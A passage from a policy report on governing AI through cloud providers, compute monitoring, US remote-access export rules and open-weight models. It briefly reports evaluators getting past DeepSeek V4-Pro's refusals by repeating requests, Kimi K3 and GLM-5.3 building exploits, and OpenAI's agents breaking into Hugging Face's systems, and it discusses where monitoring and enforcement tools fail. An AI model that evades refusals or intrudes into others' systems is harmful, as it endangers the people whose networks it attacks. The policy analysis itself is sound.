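Other signals can narrow the list. Suppose a content filter examines the customers the alarm flagged, and picks out 90% of the misusers and 1% of the honest ones. Staff then check who the remaining customers are. They clear 80 of the 100 honest customers because their business explains their behaviour, and mistakenly clear four misusers.

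| Signals used | Misusers still on the list | Honest customers still on the list | Share of the list who are misusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing use | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Computing use and content | 89 | 100 | 47% |
| Computing use, content and identity | 85 | 20 | 81% |

The provider now has 105 cases instead of more than 10,000, but it misses 15 misusers instead of one. Goemans and colleagues propose a similar combination. A suspicious request together with a jump in computing use might justify looking at particular logs, unless the activity fits the legitimate work of a customer whose identity the provider has verified.

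The improvement depends on the signals being independent. The example assumes that honest customers who set off the first alarm are no more likely than anyone else to set off the content filter. But security companies use a lot of computing power and also write a lot about attacks. If the filter picked out 20% of the honest customers on the list, about 2,000 would remain, and only 4% of the cases would involve misuse. Providers would then have to rely mostly on identity checks to separate misuse from honest use, and those checks can't identify a criminal inside a respectable security company.

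### Privacy and confidential computing

Monitoring large training runs affects few individuals because the customers are mostly big companies. Heim and colleagues note that European data protection law mainly protects individuals. The companies could still object, because the size and timing of a training run might reveal to the cloud provider when their next model will be ready, and some providers build competing models.

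Looking for misuse among ordinary customers is much more intrusive. In the invented example, a provider that relied only on the first alarm would investigate 9,999 innocent customers to find 99 misusers. Governments may also want the records for other purposes. Heim and colleagues report that in 2022 the US government ordered Microsoft, under its foreign intelligence powers, to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts.

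*Confidential computing* gives customers' data some protection by using a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed-off part of a chip that hides code and data even from the machine's owner. Many modern processors have one, including Nvidia's H100. A provider that cannot read its customers' data cannot hand it over to a government, but this also prevents the provider from checking the data for misuse.

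The same technology might let customers prove certain facts without revealing anything else. The chip can issue an *attestation*, a signed statement about the software running inside the sealed area. For example, a laboratory might prove to a regulator that it had run a particular hacking test on its model and got a particular result, without revealing the weights. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use, and that researchers had done less work on proofs about training.

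Proof that a laboratory tested its model doesn't show that its customers are using the model safely. Goemans and colleagues think monitoring the content of confidential workloads might require advances in confidential computing. A misuse filter could run inside the sealed area and send out only alarms. The provider would still have to decide how to respond to an alarm that might be false, without seeing what caused it.

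Ansari expects attested confidential computing for hosted models to take roughly two or three more years. Google already sells confidential virtual machines, and Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips support confidential computing, but none of the four hosted-model services he examined let customers use it through the normal interface. He attributes this to the companies' product decisions, not to missing technology.

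### How ready are these tools?

In September 2026, Ansari published a review of 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the use of finished models. He drew on academic papers and on documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and, in less detail, Amazon. Fifteen of the methods have a basis in commercial systems now in use.

| Type of tool | Commercial basis now | Possible in 2 to 3 years | Needs 5 to 10 years of research | Speculative |
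|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verification | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Enforcement | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All seven enforcement tools are in the first column. They include limits on how fast a customer can send requests, filters on a model's answers, and ways to shut down a running service. Companies developed many of these tools for ordinary business reasons, and a law could require companies to use them for safety.

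A tool that companies already use commercially may not be good enough for a regulator. For example, companies can record which region handled a request, but these records don't prove where the chip that processed it was. Companies also publish safety test results, usually without independent proof that they ran the tests as described.

Ansari also rated how well each tool would work against different opponents. He found none adequate against a *state-level deployer*, an organisation that has a government's resources and runs the model itself. Whoever controls the servers can usually control the filters and logs too. The tools work better when the deployer cooperates and the user has limited skills. His ratings cover commercial services, and he treats models on people's own hardware as a gap in coverage.

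The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater independently scored seven of the 20 tools for readiness, giving the same rating on five and a rating one step more cautious on the other two. Agreement was 0.74 on a standard measure, which usually counts as substantial, but 0.53 on a stricter version. Seven tools are too few to establish how reliable the ratings are.

### Can a government check the provider itself?

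A government that relies on a provider's records has to trust the provider, which is hardest when the provider and the AI developer are the same company or close partners. Google, for example, trains models in its own data centres. Heim and colleagues worry that such companies have strong reasons to collude in false reporting, because both sides gain from rapid progress. They suggest government inspections, whistleblower schemes, and possibly licences for cloud providers.

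A government could also install its own measuring equipment. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software used only the electric current to distinguish training, ordinary model use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Training was recognisable mainly because the current changes when the computer updates the weights.

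*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes software that learned only what the permitted work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording that contained training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. These results depend on complete and genuine recordings of the permitted work, which the inspector has to make on the company's own chips.

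Both experiments used a single chip, whereas the training run calculated earlier would need 100,000. One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if every chip produced one every 8.8 hours, a data centre of that size would have more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. An inspector would have to combine readings from many chips before acting on them. Gargiulo and Kulp also expect that officials would need physical access to the hardware, and probably a permanent presence on site.

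A single meter on the data centre's main power supply would be simpler. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm of large training runs, in which thousands of chips alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and exchanging results. They tested their method only on simulated data, where it detected at least 96% of undisguised training with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It analysed power use in five-minute stretches, so an inspector who treated each stretch separately could expect about three false alarms a day. Other equipment with a similar rhythm can also set it off.

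## Have governments managed to regulate AI through the cloud?

The United States has made the most attempts, and since 19 November 2026 it has had one binding rule. The rule restricts how much computing power overseas data centres can sell to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes. It covers only those companies, so it does not stop a French or American customer from using a rented model to attack a hospital. Earlier plans to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report large training runs have stalled.

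### How can a company use a chip it isn't allowed to buy?

Export controls traditionally apply to goods. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and to Chinese companies wherever they operate. But suppose a Malaysian company legally buys 10,000 Nvidia chips for a data centre near Kuala Lumpur, and a Chinese developer rents them over the internet. The developer can train the same model as if it owned the chips, without any chip entering China.

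For years the American government treated cloud computing as outside its export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs those controls, had advised that selling computing capacity was a service, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The law firm WilmerHale quotes this advice in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

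In October 2023 the Bureau barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. It didn't state whether that included a Chinese company that only rented the chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), demand then fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites projections that Malaysia's data centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. CSIS expected ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to lease 628 megawatts.

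### The plan to identify foreign customers

In October 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require cloud providers to check the identity of customers who rent enough computing power to develop frontier AI. Providers would also keep records and report high-risk customers. LawAI quotes their argument that controlling digital access "offers more precise controls" than restricting chip exports. A government can't recall a chip after its sale, but a cloud provider can reduce or cut off a customer's computing power.

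Such checks already had a legal basis. In January 2021 President Trump had used emergency powers over foreign economic transactions to order the Commerce Department to write rules for verifying cloud companies' foreign customers. The main worry then was hackers who rented American servers under false names. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 added a duty to report foreign customers' large AI training runs.

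In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out both orders. It would have required American cloud companies, and foreign firms reselling their services, to verify who their foreign customers were and to report when one trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The previous section gave the example of a laboratory that rented 100,000 chips for a month. If that laboratory had been Japanese, its provider might have had to report it, but the rule would not have covered an American laboratory placing the same order.

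When President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he removed the instruction to require reports on training runs but left his own 2021 order in place. In March 2026 LawAI still described the status of customer checks as "in flux". It also listed a separate rule from September 2024 as proposed. That rule would have required cloud providers and their clients to report on frontier AI development, including the results of safety tests.

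### The AI diffusion rule

In January 2025, just before Biden left office, his administration published a much more ambitious rule that sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely. Most other countries faced quotas, and countries under arms embargoes, such as China, were barred from buying them.

The rule also set conditions for cloud companies that wanted a general permission to build data centres abroad. An American company had to keep at least 50% of its AI computing power in the United States and 75% in the top tier as a whole, with no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. A company with a million chips could therefore put up to 250,000 in the middle tier, spread over at least four countries. Companies also had to check their customers and notify the authorities about the training of advanced models. CSIS describes the main concern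 as models trained with more than 10^26 operations, whose weights might then go to China.

This rule came closer than any other American rule to Egan and Heim's proposal, but the government never enforced it. Oracle, which had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, campaigned against it. CSIS warned that middle-tier countries would resent being kept a generation behind and might build their own AI industries outside American control.

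The quotas were also looser than they looked. Each middle-tier country could import the equivalent of 49,901 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2027, not counting small orders and chips for specially approved companies. At the computing speed Heim and colleagues estimated, a developer using a country's whole quota could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 108 days. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but did not formally do so until November 2026.

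### Congress and the remote access rule

Congress had meanwhile tried to close the rental gap through legislation. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. The version it passed adds "remote access" to the activities that export law can control. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The bill leaves the restrictions themselves to later regulations. Its definition isn't limited to chips abroad, so those regulations could also cover chips in American data centres.

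The Senate had not passed the Remote Access Security Act by mid-November. In December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence package, but the act was not among the three that Eastland (2026) named in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January. A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. Two congressmen introduced it in June (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, IANS, 2026).

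The administration acted without waiting for the Senate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. Companies now need a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know it supplies large amounts of computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or any of 22 embargoed countries. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them, with an exception for American-owned companies.

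The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how fast a group of chips can calculate. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts this at about 750 H100s. Unlike the thresholds for training compute, it doesn't depend on how long the customer uses the chips. By Heim and colleagues' estimate, 750 H100s would need almost 20 years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers much smaller projects than frontier training, and applies to running finished models as well as training new ones.

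National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips that are already abroad. If the Malaysian data centre starts renting 1,000 of its H100s to a Chinese company, it needs American permission, even though the chips stay in Malaysia. Data centres already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence.

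| Measure | Legal basis | What it would do, or does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification rule, January 2024 | Emergency economic powers, under executive orders of 2021 and 2023 | American clouds verify foreign customers and report their large training runs | Proposed only; President Trump revoked the 2023 order |
| AI diffusion rule, January 2025 | Export control law | Limits where clouds put chips; requires customer checks and notice of large training runs | Never enforced; rescinded |
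| Remote Access Security Act | Would amend export control law | Lets the Commerce Department control rentals directly | Passed the House, pending in the Senate |
| Cloud Security Act, June 2026 | Would be a new statute | Lets clouds report suspected misuse | Introduced |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Existing export control law | Requires a licence for large rentals to companies from embargoed countries | In force; comments open until 19 January 2027 |

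### How strong is the new rule?

The rule may be vulnerable in court. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau had pushed for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control rentals. The Bureau now says such rentals have been illegal since October 2023. A data centre that relied on the earlier advice could reasonably object to being punished for those rentals. The government's best answer is that it is regulating the use of exported chips, over which it already has some power, rather than cloud services in general.

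Companies may also find ways around the threshold, which counts the chips in one data centre or in several that share computing resources or workloads. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s in each of ten data centres, 7,000 in total, without exceeding the limit at any single site. If it trained one model across all ten, the rule would count them together because they would be sharing a workload. But the company might be able to run copies of a finished model without a licence, since the sites wouldn't need to work together. The Bureau can require a licence in individual cases of unacceptable risk, but it would first have to discover the arrangement.

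The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos people see. ByteDance needs a lot of computing power for these systems. CSIS expected it to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia, which would run almost 450,000 H100s, around 600 times the threshold, if each chip and its supporting equipment use about 1.4 kilowatts. Companies must report their use of the exemption, but an inspector would have to verify that chips declared for recommending videos weren't also training a language model. That requires the kind of monitoring described in the previous section.

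Nvidia has adopted its own, much looser limit. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, citing CNBC, reports that the company won't sell to customers who rent out more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. A cloud company with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 to Chinese customers and stay within Nvidia's limit, though that is more than six times the government's threshold.

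### Objections to cloud rules

Cloud companies object to the cost of checking customers. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, argued in 2023 that the biggest providers already serve banks and are used to strict compliance rules. There are also only a handful of these providers, compared with more than 4,000 American banks. This answers the objection well for Amazon or Microsoft, but less well for a small Malaysian data centre that must now trace its customers' owners and perhaps apply for a licence. Interconnected conceded that such rules would strengthen the largest providers, and noted that Microsoft and OpenAI had promoted the idea.

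The conflict with privacy law mentioned earlier matters less under the November rule, because few individuals rent 750 advanced chips. But the rule may expose business secrets, because the Bureau expects chip sellers to keep records of a data centre's customer checks, from which they may learn a lot about its business. LawAI also warns that officials with broad power to cut off computing could use that power against companies the governing party dislikes.

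The objection with the most serious long-term consequences is that customers will go elsewhere. LawAI expects strict rules to push developers towards less regulated providers and encourage countries to build their own clouds. In 2025, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that usually opposes heavy technology regulation, made a similar argument about chips, claiming that export controls had helped Huawei and hurt American firms.

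Changing cloud provider does little to help a company avoid the rules while every provider needs the same chips. Nvidia designs 80% to 95% of AI chips, according to LawAI, and the November rule applies to foreign data centres that use them. But the rule also gives Chinese developers another reason to switch to Huawei's chips, which CSIS judged to be at least one to two generations behind in early 2025. If those chips become good enough, American cloud rules will have much less effect on the companies they are meant to restrict.

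Egan and Heim argued in 2025 that America should rent AI chips to China instead of selling them, because a cloud provider keeps some control over how Chinese companies use the chips. The November rule, by contrast, treats rental mainly as a loophole. If the rule stops a Chinese developer from renting chips in Malaysia, it reduces China's access to computing power, but the American government also loses a chance to learn what the developer is doing and to cut off its access later. Renting is the better policy only if someone checks what the customer does with the chips, and no American rule in force requires a cloud provider to do that.

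### Which countries could enforce cloud rules?

A government can inspect a data centre on its own territory much more easily than one abroad. To find out which governments have this advantage, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), counted the *cloud regions* of three large American and three large Chinese cloud companies as of October 2023. A cloud region is a cluster of data centres that a customer can choose to use.

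They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Only 101 of these, in 30 countries, offered the Nvidia chips used for AI, and almost half of those were in China (27) or the United States (22). The H100, then the most powerful chip, was available in nine regions, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues call the 17 countries with H100 chips or the older A100s the "Compute North". These countries could in principle require a developer to pass an audit before training a model on their territory. Thirteen more, including Peru and Indonesia, had only weaker chips, better suited to running finished models. They could control which AI systems companies host there, but would have little influence over how developers make them. Kenya and most other countries had no AI chips from these six providers, so they could not regulate AI this way.

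Even a country in the first group might struggle to enforce strict rules alone. People interviewed for the study said developers can usually send training work to another country without much loss of performance. If the Netherlands demanded an audit, a developer could train in the United States instead. Deployment is harder to move because services such as voice assistants respond too slowly when the server is far away.

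The United States has more options, because the three largest Western cloud companies are American and it controls exports of the leading chips. It can therefore put pressure on a data centre in Malaysia, though inspecting one would be much harder without Malaysia's help. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

The survey is now old, and it counted regions but not the chips in each one. It also left out Google's own AI chips, smaller cloud companies and data centres that developers build for themselves. The concentration in the United States and China will probably last longer than any smaller country's position. Malaysia, for example, had a single region with weaker AI chips in 2023, but CSIS later expected it to have the world's third-largest data centre capacity by 2026.

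Some smaller governments have started with registration. Norway requires data centre operators to register and describe their capabilities and workloads. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA. The EU's AI Act doesn't require cloud providers to identify their customers, although separate EU legislation sets cybersecurity duties for the providers.

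### Can a cloud provider police its own partner?

Any cloud provider loses money when it cuts off a customer, but it can lose far more if it also owns part of that customer. In a hypothetical case, a laboratory pays its provider $2.4 billion a year, and the provider owns 20% of the laboratory. The provider discovers that the laboratory has started a training run without legally required safety tests. Stopping the laboratory's work for a month would cost the provider $200 million in revenue. If the delay also reduced the laboratory's value by $10 billion, the provider's stake would lose another $2 billion.

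Such ties are common. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that much frontier development happens in partnerships between the big clouds and leading AI companies. A provider that develops its own models has a different conflict of interest when a customer is also a competitor. It might investigate the competitor more harshly than its own researchers, or use a safety report to learn about the competitor's plans. A law could require providers to separate their compliance staff from their AI business and send suspicious cases to a regulator, so that providers wouldn't decide alone whether to stop the work.

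Separating staff doesn't solve the problem when the developer owns the data centre. There is no rental contract, no bill and no outside company that could refuse service. Google is in this position, and Meta used private clusters for its first Llama models. In 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, claimed that the company was investing in about 340,000 advanced Nvidia chips. A rule that applied only to companies renting out computing power would not cover what developers own and use themselves. A company can also build a cluster for its own use and rent it out later, so a cluster that was exempt at first could later come under the rule.

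A government could get some information about a company's own data centres from its suppliers. Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold to Meta, and the electricity company knows how much power each data centre uses. Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, required owners to report the location and capacity of large computing clusters, including private ones. Registration rules like Norway's could provide similar details in other countries. A regulator could then estimate how big a model the company could train, but it would need the company's own records or an on-site inspection to find out what the company was training.

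## Which approach can reach open-weight models and foreign developers?

Open-weight models are the hardest case for all four approaches. Anyone can download the weights and run them on their own hardware, without an account at an AI lab or a cloud provider. Many of the best open models also come from Chinese companies, which may have no office in the country where somebody misuses the models.

### What does a developer give up by publishing the weights?

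On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreigner access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for all its customers, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). If Anthropic had published the weights, nobody could have switched off copies people had already downloaded.

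A company that runs its own model can also watch for misuse, ban users and repair weak safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but users can often easily reverse this training.

People who want to misuse an open-weight model may not need to remove its safeguards. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, helped evaluators develop exploits and carry out simulated attacks without refusing.

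### How far behind are open models?

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many benchmarks. For hacking alone, AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The newest figure, from October, is 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer overall lag of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, as Digital Watch reports in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

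These estimates use different tests and models, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap in hacking has widened again. A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much more a closed model can do. Some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen came from two closed models in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI doesn't assume that open models will repeat those jumps on the same schedule. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest frontier models.

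Kimi K3 still completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, in one of ten attempts. According to TechInformed, Moonshot later released the weights. Extra computing power can also narrow the gap. Goemans and colleagues cite results in which the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

An attacker may not need the best model. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but the updates containing them had not yet reached users.

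### What does it take to run a large open model?

A computer has to hold a model's weights in memory to run it at a useful speed. If each parameter takes one byte, a model with a trillion parameters needs:

10^12 parameters × 1 byte = 10^12 bytes, or about one terabyte

An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has about 1.13 terabytes. That is just enough for the weights and some text for the model to process. Engineers can compress a model by storing each parameter in half a byte, usually with some loss of quality.

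| Model | Bytes per parameter | Memory for the weights | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.5 | 4 gigabytes | An ordinary laptop |
| 1 trillion parameters | 1 | 1 terabyte | One server with eight H200s |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters | 1 | 2.8 terabytes | Three such servers |

The parameter count for Kimi K3 comes from Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Few people own three such servers, but many companies could buy or rent them. The criminal in the earlier example, who rented eight chips for a week for under $3,000, could run the trillion-parameter model if the chips had enough memory.

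Cloud rules designed for training would not cover someone running an open-weight model on one rented server with eight H200s. The American remote access rule of November 2026 applies from the equivalent of about 750 H100s. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so a customer would need more than 90 of these servers to reach the threshold. Cloud rules also would not cover someone who owns the server, since they don't need a cloud provider.

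A small model on a laptop is even harder to reach, though it can do much less. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the performance of frontier models within a year. If that is still true, a rule about hosting large open models would delay wide access to a given capability by about a year. The rule could still be worth having if defenders used that time well.

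### Whom could each approach still reach?

Suppose a developer in Shanghai publishes a trillion-parameter model. The start-up from the earlier example builds its coding assistant on the model, a cloud provider offers the model to customers, and a criminal runs it on a server in his garage.

| Approach | Whom it could reach | Whom it would miss | If the developer has no local office |
|---|---|---|---|
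| System | The start-up | The criminal, who sells nothing | The start-up keeps its duties but may get little help |
| Entity | The developer before release, and large hosting platforms if the law names them | People who already have copies | The law may apply, but is hard to enforce |
| Agent | Banks, shops and websites that deal with agents | An agent that breaks in instead of asking for access | Little changes |
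| Cloud | Companies that host the model or rent out chips | The criminal's own server | Chip rules may slow the next model |

**System rules** apply to the start-up wherever its model came from. If it sold a hiring tool in Europe, it would have a high-risk provider's duties under the AI Act once those duties start. An open model makes these duties easier to meet in one respect, because the start-up can study the weights and run any test it likes. But if it finds a dangerous flaw, it can fix only its own copy.

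**Entity rules** are most effective before a model's release. A law could require the developer to test the model with its refusals removed, since users will be able to remove them. It could also require a staged release, in which selected researchers get the weights first. After publication, the developer can warn people about a problem but can't correct their copies. Goemans and colleagues accept that entity governance works poorly for open-weight models for this reason, and Ball and Ramakrishnan offer no good way to handle capable models from smaller firms.

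DeepSeek's new policy shows what such a duty might look like. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company published conditions for releasing the weights of future models. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, describes three levels, which DeepSeek will assess separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control.

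- **L1** models are weaker than the best open models in the field. DeepSeek can publish them after standard checks.
- **L2** models match or beat the best open models but not the best closed ones. They need a further risk assessment and approval from an internal ethics committee.
- **L3** models match or beat the best closed models in at least one dangerous field. DeepSeek must show an adequate safety margin before it publishes the weights. Otherwise it may delay the release, substitute another version or limit some abilities.

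DeepSeek will judge access through its own website separately, so it could sell an L3 model as a service while keeping the weights private. The policy's main weakness is that its levels are relative. If a rival published a model that could break into hospitals, a DeepSeek model slightly worse at hacking would count as L1. DeepSeek could reasonably reply that withholding the weaker model would then achieve little, but if every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all.

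**Agent rules** depend least on who made the model. A bank can refuse an agent without an ID whether it runs on Claude or on a self-hosted copy of Kimi K3. The developer of an open model can't make its users' agents carry an ID, because users control the software around the model, but a payment service can still enforce a spending limit. Ansari finds more generally that fine-tuning removes the safeguards inside a model, while those on an outside platform can survive. These rules don't stop an agent that attacks a hospital's network directly.

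**Cloud rules** can reach the companies that host open-weight models. A provider that runs an open model for customers can filter requests and close accounts, just as a laboratory can with its own closed model. It has much less control over customers who only rent its chips.

Governments could also regulate the sites where people download weights. If regulators ordered Hugging Face to remove a model, most companies would probably stop downloading it, but anyone with a copy could share it elsewhere. The order would work best in the first hours after release, when few people had copies, but few people would have tested what the model could do by then.

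### How do laws claim authority over a foreign developer?

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's guidelines count uploading a model to a public download site as doing this. The Act normally requires a developer outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, who keeps the model's documentation and deals with the authorities.

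However, the Act exempts free and open-source models from this requirement and from most documentation duties, unless they have systemic risk. Releasing a model's weights isn't always enough to qualify, because its licence must also be permissive enough. For example, Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a custom licence, so regulators would have to examine its terms.

If the Shanghai developer ignored its duties, the Commission could impose fines as large as those for high-risk systems and order it to withdraw the model. The developer could take down its own download page, but not other people's copies. If it had no money or property in Europe, the Commission would struggle to collect the fine, because courts generally don't enforce another country's penalties.

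If a developer instead announces that nobody may use its model in the EU, the Commission's guidelines treat a company that builds the model into a product for the European market as the model's provider. This gives regulators a local company to deal with, but it could also make that company responsible for describing training data it has never seen.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by what it has trained, even if it is based outside the United States. As first passed, New York's law applied to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, and Illinois's ownership filing has a similar condition. If someone in Illinois downloads a model from a company in Shanghai, it isn't obvious that the company has deployed the model in Illinois. An American court also can't hear a case against a foreign company unless the company has a sufficient connection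 to the state. Having paying customers there would help to establish that connection, but a free download might not.

These state laws have no equivalent to the European rule that can make a local company responsible. If a dangerous open model came from abroad, New York would have a claim against the developer but might be unable to enforce it. Its frontier AI law would give it no claim against the local companies that host the model or build on it.

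Many Chinese models may be trained with too little computation for the laws to cover them. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, which is 58% of the EU threshold and about 6% of the American one. Kimi K2.5 nevertheless scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's capability index, slightly above the 147.4 of xAI's Grok 4, a closed model released six months earlier. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which it labels speculative, is 5 × 10^26 operations, about 86 times the figure for Kimi K2.5. The American threshold would cover Grok 4 but not Kimi K2.5. Kimi K3 is newer and very large, so it may exceed one or both thresholds.

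Companies can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called *distillation*. New York's original law covered some models made this way, but the state dropped that provision when it adopted California's wording in March 2026, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

### Can the developer's own government do better?

The Chinese government can inspect a Chinese developer, stop a release and punish the people responsible. In August 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argued that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not yet decided how to balance them. The month before, President Xi Jinping had called for more open-source AI in a speech that also stressed security.

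China's Ministry of Commerce has since proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The draft could also restrict overseas use of language models that officials consider "world-leading". Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' hacking abilities.

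The proposal probably contributed to these decisions, but it isn't the only possible reason. A company can charge more for its best model if customers can't run it themselves. Companies also worry about misuse. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

These controls could make people outside China safer, but foreign governments have no say in them. Beijing might allow a model that Washington considers dangerous, or keep a powerful one for its own use. A foreign government that wants more influence over Chinese developers can restrict the chips they need, as the United States does, or negotiate common standards for release.

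### What would people lose if governments restricted open models?

A hospital can run an open model in its own building without sending patients' records to another company. A business can adapt the model to its work and keep using the same version for years, because nobody else can change or withdraw it. Researchers can examine the weights directly, and AISI says some of its safety research depends on this.

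Open models are often cheaper too, which helps attackers as well as honest users. For tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated an average cost of $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, about 45 times less. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI didn't run the open models through their developers' own services, so actual costs may differ.

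A ban on Chinese open models would probably hurt smaller companies most. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues against a British ban because many British firms can't afford the largest American laboratories' fees. It cites an estimate from A16Z, an American venture capital firm, that about 80% of start-ups using open models rely on Chinese ones. A16Z invests in start-ups, so it has an interest in cheap models, but the point about cost doesn't depend on the exact percentage.

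Defenders also use open-weight models. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can protect against millions more.

### Restrict release, or regulate hosts and uses?

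The best argument for restricting the release of open-weight models is that no one can keep a dangerous model out of circulation after it is released. Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, is quoted in The Next Web as saying the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He thinks Delangue's claim is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders.

Critics reply that a restriction by one country would mostly move users to another country's models. An article in Just Security argues that if the United States shut down open-weight development, the rest of the world would build on Chinese models and China's progress would probably not slow. Another article there objects that export controls would force developers to check who downloads a model, which would end open access while doing little about misuse at home. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a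 Solution, Not a Threat* considers the loss of innovation and liberty a greater risk than the security threat. Cato is a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation.

American courts might also limit what the government can do. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks any licensing scheme should include free speech protections anyway.

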